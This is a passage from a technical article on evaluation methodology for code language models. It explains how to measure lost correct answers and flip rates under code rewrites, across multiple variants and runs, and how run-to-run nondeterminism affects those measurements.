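To count as right, an assertion had to pass three checks:

- It follows the instructions, which ask for one assertion per assignment in a fixed timing format.
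- It names the right signal and the right value.
- Its condition is logically equivalent to the reference condition.

For the last check, the scorer compared the two conditions on every row of a truth table, with up to 16 true-or-false terms (65,536 rows). It treated different spellings of the same comparison, such as `!a` and `a == 0`, as equal. Before comparing, it translated renamed identifiers back to the originals. Otherwise, every assertion about `id_000` would have failed to match a reference about `valid`, and IF would have been 100% for a reason unrelated to the model.

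### The six results

| Model | Rewrite | *N* | *B* | *T* | *L* | *G* | Accuracy change | IF | Any-flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Reordering | 280 | 196 | 188 | 19 | 11 | −2.9 | 9.7% | 10.7% |
| Qwen | Renaming | 295 | 206 | 203 | 21 | 18 | −1.0 | 10.2% | 13.2% |
| Qwen | Parentheses | 295 | 206 | 173 | 45 | 12 | −11.2 | 21.8% | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek | Reordering | 280 | 149 | 163 | 24 | 38 | +5.0 | 16.1% | 22.1% |
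| DeepSeek | Renaming | 295 | 159 | 188 | 31 | 60 | +9.8 | 19.5% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek | Parentheses | 295 | 159 | 147 | 43 | 31 | −4.1 | 27.0% | 25.1% |

Each model lost some correct answers under every rewrite, even in the two cases where accuracy rose. With so few programs, most of the accuracy changes can't be distinguished from zero. Both models had their highest IF when parentheses were added, which is surprising because extra parentheses only make the grouping more explicit.

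The choice of rate can change which rewrite looks worst. DeepSeek's any-flip rate was highest under renaming, with 31 losses and 60 gains, but its IF was highest under the parentheses rewrite, with 43 losses and 31 gains.

In four of the six cases, the share of wrong answers that became right, *G*/(*N* − *B*), was higher than the share of right answers that became wrong, though there is no obvious reason why a rewrite should help. For DeepSeek under renaming, 60 of the 136 wrong answers became right, or 44%.

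Work on compressed models suggests an explanation. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that compression often left accuracy almost unchanged despite many "flips", which are individual answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. When they compressed Llama2-70b-chat to 4-bit precision, for example, 5.0% of its right answers on a multiple-choice test changed, against 13.2% of its wrong ones. They traced the difference to the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices, which is smaller on average when the first choice is wrong, so a small disturbance is more likely to change a wrong answer. With four options, a changed wrong answer has roughly a one in three chance of being right.

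Something similar could happen when the input changes instead of the model. Many wrong assertions are probably one small mistake away from being right, even though an assertion isn't a multiple-choice answer. Aditi's counts aren't enough to determine whether this explains the gains.

### Checking the losses by hand

A loss might be a scoring error rather than a model error, so Aditi read five losses for each combination of model and rewrite, or 30 of the 183 in the table.

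All 15 of Qwen's were real failures. In one kind, the model dropped the negation of an earlier branch, as in writing `load` instead of `!reset && load`. In another, it required the earlier branch's condition to be true when it should have been false. It also negated "or" conditions incorrectly, changing `!(a || b)` to `!a || !b`. When `a` is true and `b` is false, the first is false and the second is true.

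Thirteen of DeepSeek's 15 failures were also errors in the logical conditions. In the other two, the model had merged several assignments into one assertion. The instructions were to write one assertion per assignment, so Aditi counted these two as failures but reported them separately from the logical errors.

None of the 30 sampled losses was a scoring error, which is good evidence that most of the losses are real. A small error rate is still possible. If the scorer were wrong about 5% of losses, a random sample of 30 would contain no errors about a fifth of the time.

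Reviewing only the losses also misses scoring mistakes in the other cells. If the scorer wrongly rejects a correct answer on the original and accepts the answer on the variant, the table shows a gain that never happened. Aditi's six results include 170 gains, so a reviewer with limited time should probably read some of those too, along with a few items scored right both times.

### What two accuracies can tell you

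Many papers report only the accuracy on the originals and on the variants. These accuracies fix the totals *B*, *T* and *N* but not the four cells. A reader who also knows the number of losses can calculate the other three cells.

No cell can be negative, which limits the possible losses. They can't exceed *B*, since only a right answer can be lost, and they can't exceed *N* − *T*, the number of wrong answers on the variants. If accuracy falls, there must also be at least *B* − *T* losses. Putting these together gives

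$$\max(0,\; B - T) \;\le\; L \;\le\; \min(B,\; N - T).$$

For DeepSeek under renaming, *B* is 159 and *N* − *T* is 107, so the number of losses could be from 0 to 107, and IF could be from 0 to 107/159 = 67.3%. *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* (2021) gives the same upper limit for a different problem, predicting how many right answers developers will lose when they replace an old model with a new one.

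*Statistical independence* gives a useful reference point inside this range. Suppose that whether the model gets a variant right has nothing to do with whether it got the original right. Then the share of right answers that go wrong is simply the error rate on the variants:

$$\text{IF}_{\text{independent}} = \frac{N - T}{N} = \frac{107}{295} = 36.3\%.$$

Here are the same figures for all six results:

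| Model and rewrite | Lowest possible IF | Measured IF | IF under independence | Highest possible IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reordering | 4.1% | 9.7% | 32.9% | 46.9% |
| Qwen, renaming | 1.5% | 10.2% | 31.2% | 44.7% |
| Qwen, parentheses | 16.0% | 21.8% | 41.4% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek, reordering | 0% | 16.1% | 41.8% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek, renaming | 0% | 19.5% | 36.3% | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek, parentheses | 7.5% | 27.0% | 50.2% | 93.1% |

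The measured IF is well below the value expected under independence in every case. Even a fairly unstable model should score below that value, though, because some items are easier than others and a model tends to get the easy ones right in any form.

Sometimes the accuracies alone show that IF must be high. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) asked models to predict the output of short programs. Llama 3.2 got 26.5% right on the original code and 6.6% with the loops unrolled. The two figures may cover different programs, since a program without a loop has nothing to unroll. If they cover the same ones, the model lost at least 19.9/26.5, or 75%, of its right answers. Renaming variables raised the same model's accuracy to 37.5%, and with those accuracies IF could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

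Equal accuracies are also weak evidence of stability. Singh examined 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on a single task. The two accuracies were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different items right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 items went from right to wrong and 34 went from wrong to right.

One more paired number is enough to fill in the whole table. If a paper gives both accuracies and the any-flip rate, a reader can recover the losses from

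$$L = \frac{(L + G) - (T - B)}{2},$$

which for DeepSeek under renaming is (91 − 29)/2 = 31. This is a good reason to publish the any-flip rate even when IF is the main result.

### Where each rate can mislead

None of the four rates counts cases where one wrong answer changes to another. The table shows results for two of the method-naming models that Rabin and colleagues tested, under variable renaming on their smallest dataset. All rows except IF are shares of all variants. The any-flip rate and IF are calculated from Rabin and colleagues' breakdown.

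| | code2vec | GGNN |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction changed in any way | 54.9% | 28.2% |
| Right on the original | 3.5% | 16.4% |
| Losses | 1.18% | 0.59% |
| Gains | 0.57% | 0.54% |
| Any-flip rate | 1.75% | 1.13% |
| IF | 33.7% | 3.6% |

More than half of code2vec's predictions changed, but only 1.75% changed from right to wrong or back.

Whether to count changes from one wrong answer to another depends on the task. Dutta and colleagues left them out of their flips metric. When the answer is free text, two models rarely produce exactly the same wrong answer, so nearly every wrong item would count as changed. This reason applies strongly to generated code. On multiple-choice tests, where including these changes would have raised their figures by about 20% to 40%, they thought users might not care which wrong option the model picks. That reason applies less well to code, since most users would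 much prefer a program that crashes to one that silently deletes the wrong file.

When there are only two possible labels, every changed answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Hort and colleagues found that rewrites changed the label in 49% of cases for two models that classify C functions as faulty or not. That percentage can be used as an any-flip rate. Calculating IF from it also requires the correct labels, because a change from "faulty" to "not faulty" could make the answer either wrong or right.

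The same table shows that the any-flip rate can be misleading for a weak model. The two any-flip rates are close, but code2vec lost a third of its right answers and GGNN lost less than a twentieth. Code2vec's any-flip rate is low mainly because the model is almost always wrong, so losing a third of its few right answers barely affects a rate that divides by all items.

IF avoids this problem but creates another, because each model has its own denominator. Qwen's IF under renaming covers the 206 items Qwen got right on the original, and DeepSeek's covers a different set of 159. A stronger model will usually have more hard items in its set, and it is probably more likely to get those wrong after a rewrite, so comparing the two rates could be unfair to the stronger model. The fix is to compare the models only on items that both got right on the original. That comparison requires item-by-item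 results, because Aditi's totals don't give the size of the shared set, which could be anything from 70 to 159 items.

Rewrites should also be compared on the same programs. The reordering results leave out two programs with 15 items between them, and each model had answered ten of those items correctly. To compare reordering with renaming fairly, an evaluator should leave the same two programs out of the renaming results.

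If a model gets nothing right on the originals, IF is 0/0. The evaluator should report it as undefined, since 0% would make a model that always fails look perfectly stable. A very small *B* makes IF almost as uninformative. In FormalBench, where models write specifications for 700 Java programs, CodeLlama-34B succeeded on 0.1% of the originals, a single program, in the simplest setting. With one variant of that program, its IF could only be 0% or 100%. Evaluators should publish *B* next to every IF so that readers can see when this happens.

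At the other extreme, IF can look reassuring for a model that is nearly always right. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) points this out about a score for model updates that has the same formula as CR. Suppose a model gets 990 of 1,000 items right on the originals and 990 right on the variants, but all ten errors on the variants are on items it originally got right. Its IF is only 1%. The paper recommends also reporting what share of the errors after a change were already there before it. That share is 0% in this example and 76/107, or 71%, for DeepSeek under renaming, so 29% of DeepSeek's errors on the renamed circuits were new.

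The size of an item also affects the result. Suppose Aditi had scored whole programs, counting a program as right only if all its assertions were right. A program with eight right assertions would then count as not surviving if just one became wrong after the rewrite. If each of the eight had a 90% chance of surviving, independently of the others, the program would survive only 43% of the time.

Scoring larger items doesn't always raise IF, however. If a program has four right assertions out of eight and loses all four, an evaluator who scores assertions counts four losses. An evaluator who scores programs counts none, because the program was never right to begin with. Two studies that score items of different sizes can therefore get very different values of IF from the same outputs.

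Every rate also depends on how the scorer marks answers. In a small test on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from the model's text, and measured accuracy on the same outputs rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. DeepSeek's merged assertions are a milder example. A more lenient scorer might have accepted them, which would have turned some losses into items right both times. It might also have accepted more answers on the originals, so it's hard to predict whether IF would rise or fall. The evaluator should at least use the same scorer on both versions and settle its rules before looking at the losses.

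### Other meanings of "flip rate"

Papers use "flip rate" for several quantities, some of which differ by a factor of three on the same data. Dutta and colleagues' flips metric has the same formula as the any-flip rate, but it compares two models on one input instead of one model on two inputs. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which is about replacing an image classifier with a newer one, defines a "negative flip rate" that counts only losses but divides by all items. The "flip rate" in FormalBench, by Le-Cong and colleagues, also counts only losses, but it divides by the number of variants of programs for which the model's original specification passed the verifier.

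| Term | Used by | Formula | DeepSeek under renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-flip rate | Aditi | (*L* + *G*)/*N* | 30.8% |
| Flips | Dutta and colleagues | (*L* + *G*)/*N* | 30.8% |
| Negative flip rate | *Positive-Congruent Training* | *L*/*N* | 10.5% |
| Flip rate | Le-Cong and colleagues | *L*/*B* | 19.5% |

FormalBench's flip rate is therefore a form of IF. Its "CR" stands for completeness rate, not conditional robustness, and measures how many deliberately broken programs a specification catches. FormalBench counts a variant as failed when the verifier returns "unknown", so some of the failures it reports may be specifications that were true but too vague to prove.

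Confusing these definitions can lead to large errors. FormalBench reports a flip rate of 29.2% for GPT-4o, which passed the verifier on 11.9% of the originals and 10.9% of the variants. If we treat the two sets as matched, losses make up about 3.5% of all items and gains about 2.5%, for an any-flip rate of roughly 6%. Reading the 29.2% as an any-flip rate would make GPT-4o look about as unstable as DeepSeek under renaming, when its any-flip rate is about a fifth of DeepSeek's. By IF, GPT-4o is the less stable of the two, at 29.2% compared with 19.5% for DeepSeek.

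Other papers use the term for experiments that don't rewrite the input. *Exact on Paper* (2026) measures a "correctness flip rate" when the same requests run in a different order or with different settings in the serving software. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a flip is a change of answer after the user expresses doubt. Before comparing two flip rates, a reader should check what changed between runs, whether changes from wrong to correct count, and what the denominator is.

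## Measuring several rewrites of the same input

When each item has several variants, the evaluator has to decide how to combine the results. One option is to average over all the variants. Another is to count an item only if the model gets every variant right, which gives the *worst-case pass rate*. The two can look very different on the same data, as in this example with four items and three variants:

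| Item | Original | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The model gets two of the four items right on the original and on each variant, so its accuracy is always 50%. It gets items 1 and 2 right on the original but gets one of their six variants wrong, so the average IF is 1/6. Only item 1 is right on every variant, so the worst-case pass rate is 1/4. Item 2 breaks at least once, so the share of originally right items that break is 1/2.

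This function computes these rates, along with two others explained below:

```python
def multi_variant_rates(original, variants):
    # original: one verdict per item
    # variants: one list of verdicts per item
    N, B = len(original), sum(original)
    pairs = [v for o, vs in zip(original, variants) if o for v in vs]
    robust = sum(all(vs) for vs in variants)
    lost = sum(o and not all(vs) for o, vs in zip(original, variants))
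    gained = sum(not o and any(vs) for o, vs in zip(original, variants))
    return {
        "average IF": 1 - sum(pairs) / len(pairs),
        "worst-case pass": robust / N,
        "lost at least once": lost / B,
        "robust drop": (B - robust) / B,
        "robust relative": (lost + gained) / N,
    }
```

The function assumes that the model got at least one original right and that every item has a variant. Items without variants need to be removed first, because Python's `all([])` is `True` and the function would count them as robust.

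If some items have more variants than others, the IF can also be averaged in two ways. Suppose a model originally gets two items right. One has a single variant, which the model gets wrong, and the other has nine, all of which it gets right. Averaging over the ten variants gives an IF of 10%, while averaging within each item first and then across items gives 50%. The second method weights items equally, which is usually better if the evaluator cares about tasks.

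### ReCode's three metrics

Wang and colleagues defined three metrics for ReCode that later papers have reused. For each prompt *x* and each kind of rewrite, they make *s* random variants and draw *n* outputs from the model for each variant. They then check whether the model's first outputs for the *s* variants are all correct, whether its second outputs are all correct, and so on. If *r*ₓ is the number of these *n* checks that succeed for prompt *x*, and there are *N* prompts, *robust pass* is

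$$\text{RP}_s@k = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\binom{n - r_x}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

This is the pass@*k* formula with a stricter definition of success. With one output per variant, as in ReCode's main results, it equals the worst-case pass rate.

*Robust drop* compares robust pass with ordinary accuracy on the originals:

$$\text{RD}_s@k = \frac{\text{Pass}@k - \text{RP}_s@k}{\text{Pass}@k}.$$

*Robust relative* counts changes in both directions. With one output per prompt, it is

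$$\text{RR}_s@1 = \frac{RC_s^{[-]} + RC_s^{[+]}}{N},$$

where *RC*ₛ[−] is the number of items that are right on the original and wrong on at least one variant, and *RC*ₛ[+] is the number that are wrong on the original and right on at least one variant. With a single variant per item, this is the any-flip rate.

The metrics treat losses and gains differently:

| Metric | Right on the original, wrong on at least one variant | Wrong on the original, right on at least one variant |
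|---|---|---|
| Robust pass | Counts as a failure | Counts as a success only if right on all variants |
| Robust drop | Raises the drop | Lowers the drop only if right on all variants |
| Robust relative | Raises the rate | Raises the rate |

Robust drop is a net figure, not the share of right answers that break, because robust pass doesn't require the original to be right. In the four-item example, the two are equal, at 50%. If item 3 had been right on all three variants, robust drop would be zero, although item 2 would still break.

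Robust drop can be negative. When Wang and colleagues put the task descriptions into the past tense, CodeGen-2B-mono went from 38 right answers out of 164 to 41, a robust drop of −7.9%. Its robust relative was 3.05%, which means five items changed between right and wrong. Because this rewrite has only one version, four of those items must have become right and one must have become wrong.

With several variants, the published metrics no longer give the exact number of losses, but they do limit it. Let *B* be the number of items right on the original, *R* the number right on every variant, and *F* the number that robust relative counts. Then the number of items lost at least once, *L*, satisfies

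$$B - R \;\le\; L \;\le\; \frac{F + B - R}{2}.$$

The lower limit holds because at most *R* of the *B* items can have survived every variant. If *L* is above the lower limit, each extra loss must be offset by an item that was wrong on the original and right on every variant. *F* counts both, which limits how many extra losses there can be. For CodeGen-16B-mono with dead code inserted, *B* is 90, *R* is 26 and *F* is 74, so between 64 and 69 of the 90 right answers failed on at least one variant. Robust drop alone gives only the lower limit, 64 of 90, or 71%.

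The three metrics can also disagree about which model is best. These are ReCode's results for three models with about 6 billion parameters each, on HumanEval with rewritten task descriptions:

| Model | Accuracy on the originals | Robust pass (higher is better) | Robust drop (lower is better) | Robust relative (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6B-mono | 26.2% | **10.4%** | 60.5% | 27.4% |
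| InCoder-6B | 15.2% | 6.7% | **56.0%** | 15.9% |
| GPT-J-6B | 12.2% | 3.7% | 70.0% | **11.0%** |

Each model scores best on one metric. GPT-J's result is the least impressive, because it solved only 20 of the 164 original problems and so had few correct answers to lose. Wang and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting all three metrics, but none of them measures the share of correct answers lost under at least one rewrite, which is probably what most readers want to know.

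### Why the number of variants matters

Suppose that each variant has a 10% chance of turning a right answer wrong. If the failures are independent, the chance that an item breaks on at least one of *s* variants is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^s.$$

If each variant has a 10% chance of failing on any item, independently of the others, 41% of items will be expected to fail on at least one of five variants. But if the same 10% of items fail on every variant, that share stays at 10% however many variants the evaluator tries.

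| Variants per item | Average IF | Lost at least once, independent failures | Lost at least once, same items always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 10% | 27% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 10% |
| 38 | 10% | 98% | 10% |

Adding variants of the same kind makes the average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. But as variants are added, the share of correct answers lost on at least one of them can never fall, and the worst-case pass rate can never rise. Worst-case figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of variants and the same rewrites.

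Wang and colleagues chose five variants after trying every number from one to ten on CodeGen-16B-mono. As they added variants, the measured drop grew but began to level off, while the computation required grew in proportion to their number. They considered five a good balance between the two, though it does not establish the worst case. Extra variants increased the measured drop more for rewrites of task descriptions and code syntax, which have more possible versions, than for other rewrites.

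No fixed number of rewrites may be enough to show that a model is robust. In *CodeFort*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) define a model as robust to a kind of rewrite if it succeeds on every possible version, and they point out that a variable can be renamed in infinitely many ways. A worst-case pass rate from five or ten random versions is therefore an optimistic estimate of robustness by this definition.

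Real failures fall somewhere between the two extremes in the table, and ReCode's results suggest roughly where. Its ten rewrites of task descriptions, applied one at a time, gave CodeGen-16B-mono robust drops between −2% and 42%. If their failures had been independent, the combined drop would have been about 95%. If every failure had fallen on items that the worst rewrite already broke, it would have been 42%. The actual drop was 58%, much closer to complete overlap. This calculation is crude because robust drop is a net figure, but it suggests that some items fail under many different rewrites while others survive nearly all of them.

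### Unequal comparisons

ReCode's comparison between categories of rewrite is skewed because a model has many more chances to fail in some categories than in others. Wang and colleagues count a problem as solved in a category only if the model answers correctly on every version of every rewrite in it. Random rewrites have five versions each, but fixed ones, such as changing tabs to spaces, have only one. As a result, each problem has 38 variants for task descriptions but only ten for code format.

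ReCode concludes that models are most sensitive to changes in code syntax, but it would be more accurate to say that they are sensitive to dead code, since that one rewrite causes most of the effect. CodeGen-16B-mono solved 54.9% of the HumanEval completion problems in their original form, but only 15.9% when it had to solve a problem under all six syntax rewrites for it to count. Inserting dead code alone also lowered the score to 15.9%, while none of the other five rewrites lowered it below 47%. For six of the nine models tested, the score for dead code was identical to the score for the whole syntax category.

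Comparisons between papers can go wrong in the same way. Zhang and colleagues used ReCode to test a training method that makes models more robust, but they used ten variants per rewrite instead of five to make the test harder and separate the models more clearly. Before any extra training, CodeGen-6B's robust pass for function-name rewrites in their paper was 14.4% on HumanEval and MBPP combined. Combining ReCode's results for the two benchmarks in the same proportions gives 23.7%. A reader comparing the two figures might think the model had become worse.

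Those two results differ in decoding as well as in the number of variants. Zhang and colleagues drew five answers per prompt, while ReCode's main results use greedy decoding. For function-name rewrites on HumanEval, Wang and colleagues measured a robust drop of 30.0% for CodeGen-16B-mono with five variants and greedy decoding. With random sampling the drop was 40.4%, even though they used only one variant per rewrite. A likely reason is that a sampled answer can be wrong by chance, even when the rewrite didn't make the task harder.

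It also helps to check how many of the variants are different. Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, extended ReCode to Java, C++ and JavaScript. They made five variants with every rewrite, but they note that some or all of the five can be identical, especially when the rewrite is deterministic or the text is very short. They argue that this doesn't affect their results, since it reflects how little variation some rewrites produce. But they sampled answers at a low temperature, which they say still gives varied outputs for identical prompts. When variants are identical, requiring five successes therefore partly tests whether the model answers the same prompt correctly each time.

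### Softer rules than all or nothing

An evaluator can also require success on most of the variants instead of all of them. Rabbi and colleagues scored the same models by two rules, one requiring all five variants to succeed and the other at least three. These are some of their robust drops for rewritten task descriptions:

| Model and language | All five right | At least three right |
|---|---|---|
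| Magicoder, Java | 33% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, Java | 52% | 14% |
| Magicoder, C++ | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, C++ | 34% | 7% |
| InCoder-6B, C++ | 48% | 1% |

On Java, Qwen looks much more fragile than Magicoder under the strict rule, but the gap is only three points under the softer rule. On C++ the order reverses, although both gaps are small. InCoder's drop almost disappears under the softer rule, but its individual answers may still have been unstable, since that rule allows up to two failures in five and gives credit for problems that the model originally got wrong.

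The choice of threshold has a large effect. If each of five variants independently breaks a right answer 10% of the time, 41% of items fail the strict rule but fewer than 1% fail the softer one. A threshold of three in five makes sense if a user would generate five answers and take a majority vote. Otherwise it seems hard to justify over the average, which uses all the results and needs no cutoff.

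### When an attacker chooses the variants

*Attack success rate* looks very similar to the share of items lost at least once. It is usually the share of originally right items for which an attacker finds a variant that the model gets wrong:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{originally right items that the attacker breaks}}{\text{originally right items attacked}}.$$

Unlike a ReCode-style evaluation, an attacker uses the model's answers to decide which variant to try next. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2025) describes a threat model in which the attacker can't see the model's parameters or training data, but can submit inputs, observe the outputs and keep refining the attack. Zhang and colleagues mention CARROT, an attack that does this kind of search by hill climbing, which means making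 small changes and building on the ones that work best.

An attacker with unlimited attempts has an advantage even without learning anything from the model's answers. If 1% of the possible variants break an item, a random sample of five will include at least one of them about 5% of the time, and a sample of 500 will do so more than 99% of the time. Feedback from the answers should make the search faster. An attack success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts allowed per item, the permitted rewrites and the search method.

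An attack also can't replace an average over variants. Most attacks concentrate on variants that seem likely to make the model fail, and many stop at the first failure, so the variants they try are not a fair sample. If an attack first makes the model fail on its 40th attempt, that doesn't mean the model fails on one in 40 variants of that item.

Wang and colleagues left such attacks out of ReCode because they take more compute and make it hard to keep the rewrites natural. ReCode's "worst case" is therefore the worst of a few random variants, and a model with a high robust pass score could still be easy to attack.

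### Which summary to use

The average IF is usually the most useful summary for someone choosing a coding assistant. A developer normally writes a function in one style, so they need to know how often a change of style would have turned a right answer into a wrong one. The average is also the fairest way to compare kinds of rewrite that have different numbers of variants.

The worst-case pass rate suits a team whose tool must handle a fixed list of styles, such as the naming conventions of the team's existing projects. It measures both ability and stability, so a model can improve its score by solving more problems without becoming more stable.

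The share lost at least once is better for finding weak spots, because it gives a list of items to investigate. Comparing it with the average also shows how concentrated the failures are. If the average IF is 10% and 12% of items break at least once over five variants, a few items are failing almost every time, and a developer could perhaps learn to recognise them. If 40% break at least once, the failures are spread widely and will be harder to predict.

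Attack success rate belongs in security work, such as malware detection. For everything else, the evaluator should choose the variants before running any model and publish the verdict for every item on every variant. Readers can then calculate any other summary they need, and can compare two studies using only the rewrites and number of variants they share.

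## Separating the effect of a rewrite from run-to-run variation

A model can lose a correct answer even when the input hasn't changed. Suppose a model solves every item with probability 0.7 on each run, and an evaluator runs the same inputs twice. On average, the second run fails on 30% of the items that the first run got right, which is an IF of 30%. Losses make up 21% of all items and gains another 21%, so the any-flip rate is 42%. If the evaluator had renamed the variables before the second run, they could easily attribute all of these flips to the renaming.

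The size of the effect depends on how the failures are spread over the items, and accuracy doesn't reveal that. These three models all have an accuracy of 70%:

| Chance of success on each run | IF on a rerun | Any-flip rate on a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on every item | 30% | 42% |
| 100% on half the items, 40% on the other half | 17% | 24% |
| 100% on seven items in ten, 0% on the rest | 0% | 0% |

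If a model solves an item with probability *p*, two independent runs disagree on it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The average of this over all items is the *rerun flip rate*, the share of items whose correctness changes when the evaluator runs the same input again. The IF on a rerun uses the same quantity with a different denominator:

$$\text{rerun flip rate} = 2\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)], \qquad \text{rerun IF} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}.$$

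Items that the model always or never solves add nothing to either rate. Nobody knows *p* in advance, so the evaluator has to run the unchanged inputs at least twice. If the model solves an item in *c* of *m* runs, the share of pairs of runs that disagree on it is

$$\frac{2c(m-c)}{m(m-1)},$$

and the average of this over the items estimates the rerun flip rate.

### Rerun flip rates in practice

Coding agents can have high rerun flip rates. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of operations research tasks, reports three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the Claude Code agent with the same settings. Of 107 tasks, the agent solved 47 at least once but only 14 all three times. On each of the 33 tasks it solved only once or twice, two of the three possible pairs of runs disagree, so the rerun flip rate is two thirds of 33/107, or 21%. On average, a run solved 29 tasks and a second run failed 11 of those,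 which gives a rerun IF of 38%. An IF of 38% between one run on the original tasks and one on rewritten versions would therefore be no evidence that the rewrite had an effect. The estimate is rough, partly because the benchmark's developers picked one of the three runs for its similarity to their main results.

*WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) found lower but still substantial flip rates for agents that build web applications. With nothing changed between runs and the model's randomness set to the minimum, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped in one comparison and 104 of 820 (12.7%) in another. The benchmark makes flips more common than they would be on separate tasks, because each project is a chain of 20 tasks and an agent that fails a task twice doesn't get to try the rest. One unlucky failure can therefore flip many later tasks.

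A model's overall accuracy can stay stable across runs even when its results on individual inputs change. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on 43 requirements and got a success rate close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases differed between runs for ten of the requirements.

### Lucky successes inflate IF

IF covers only items that the model answered correctly in their original form. If the evaluator ran the originals just once, some of those successes were lucky, and the model will fail many of the lucky ones on the next run whether or not the input is rewritten.

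Suppose the second model in the table above attempts 1,000 items. It always solves 500 of them and solves each of the others 40% of the time. In the first run it gets 700 right, the 500 reliable items and 200 of the others. Suppose a rewrite then lowers the chance of success on the reliable items from 100% to 90% and doesn't affect the others.

| | Reliable items lost | Lucky items lost | Share of the 700 lost |
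|---|---|---|---|
| Run the original again | 0 of 500 | 120 of 200 | 17% |
| Run the variant | 50 of 500 | 120 of 200 | 24% |

The IF is 24%, but the rewrite accounts for only seven points of it.

One remedy is to run both versions many times and compare the success rates for each item. This involves no selection, so luck in any one run can't bias the comparison. Here it would show a drop from 100% to 90% on the reliable items and no change on the others.

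A cheaper remedy needs only three runs per item. The evaluator uses the first run of the original to choose the items, then runs the original again and runs the variant, and compares the losses in those two runs. The lucky items are in both comparisons, so they cancel out. If *q* is the chance of success on the variant, the difference between the two IFs is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-q)]}{\mathbb{E}[p]} - \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{\mathbb{E}[p]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(p-q)]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}.$$

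This is the average drop in the chance of success, with more weight on items the model usually gets right. It can be negative if the rewrite helps.

Keeping only items that the model solves several times in a row reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If the evaluator requires three successes, about 32 of the 500 unreliable items still pass, and the rerun IF falls from 17% to under 4%. The three runs used for selection can't also serve as the baseline, because the model solved every selected item in all three.

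Comparing the any-flip rate with the rerun flip rate is also useful, but it has a blind spot. Suppose that a model solves an item half the time and a rewrite makes it fail every time. The original and the variant then disagree in half of all comparisons, and so do two runs of the original. The any-flip rate looks like ordinary variation even though the rewrite has destroyed the model's ability to solve the item. Rerunning the variant as well fixes this, because

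$$\text{any-flip rate} - \frac{F_{\text{original}} + F_{\text{variant}}}{2} = \mathbb{E}[(p-q)^2],$$

where the two *F*s are the rerun flip rates on each version. Apart from sampling error, the difference is zero only if the rewrite leaves every item's chance of success unchanged. In the example it is 0.5 − (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. Since the differences are squared, this catches rewrites that help some items and hurt others by the same amount, which a comparison of average success rates would miss.

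### Does temperature 0 remove the variation?

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called *temperature* controls how randomly they choose it. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, which is the greedy decoding that Aditi used. Output can still vary between runs at this setting, so a flip is not necessarily due to the rewrite. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) nevertheless describes the output as deterministic, and many evaluators assume the same.

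In practice, the probabilities themselves can change slightly between runs. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers normally process several users' requests together in a batch, and that the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Floating-point sums depend on that order, as the earlier examples with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 showed. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the difference in rounding can change which one ranks first, and the model then generates the rest of the text from a different token.

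*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured how batching affects the output of small models. It compared two solo runs of each sequence with a run in a batch of 32. The two solo runs always agreed. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, batching changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), all within the 4.3% of steps where the top two tokens had nearly equal scores. Small rates like this add up over a long answer. On a set of maths problems, 53.8% of answers differed somewhere between the solo and batched runs before the model was trained to be more decisive.

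Run-to-run variation also depends on the number format. On another GPU, the same model had 320 changed tokens in bfloat16, 45 in float16 (both 16-bit formats) and none in 32-bit precision. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found almost no variation in accuracy at 32 bits across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. But 32-bit precision roughly doubles the memory and computation, and people who use a model through a company's servers usually can't choose it. The originals and the variants should also use the same format, because *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, 2026) found that the two 16-bit formats gave different outputs on identical hardware.

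A quick check for determinism can miss variation that appears only at some input lengths. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batching changed the scores at about 55% of steps with 256-token inputs and at none with 512-token inputs.

However, reruns can produce different text and still get the same score. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 different programs per experiment at temperature 0, all of them correct and differing only in things like variable names and comments. On tasks that are easy for a model, the rerun flip rate could be zero even though the text keeps changing.

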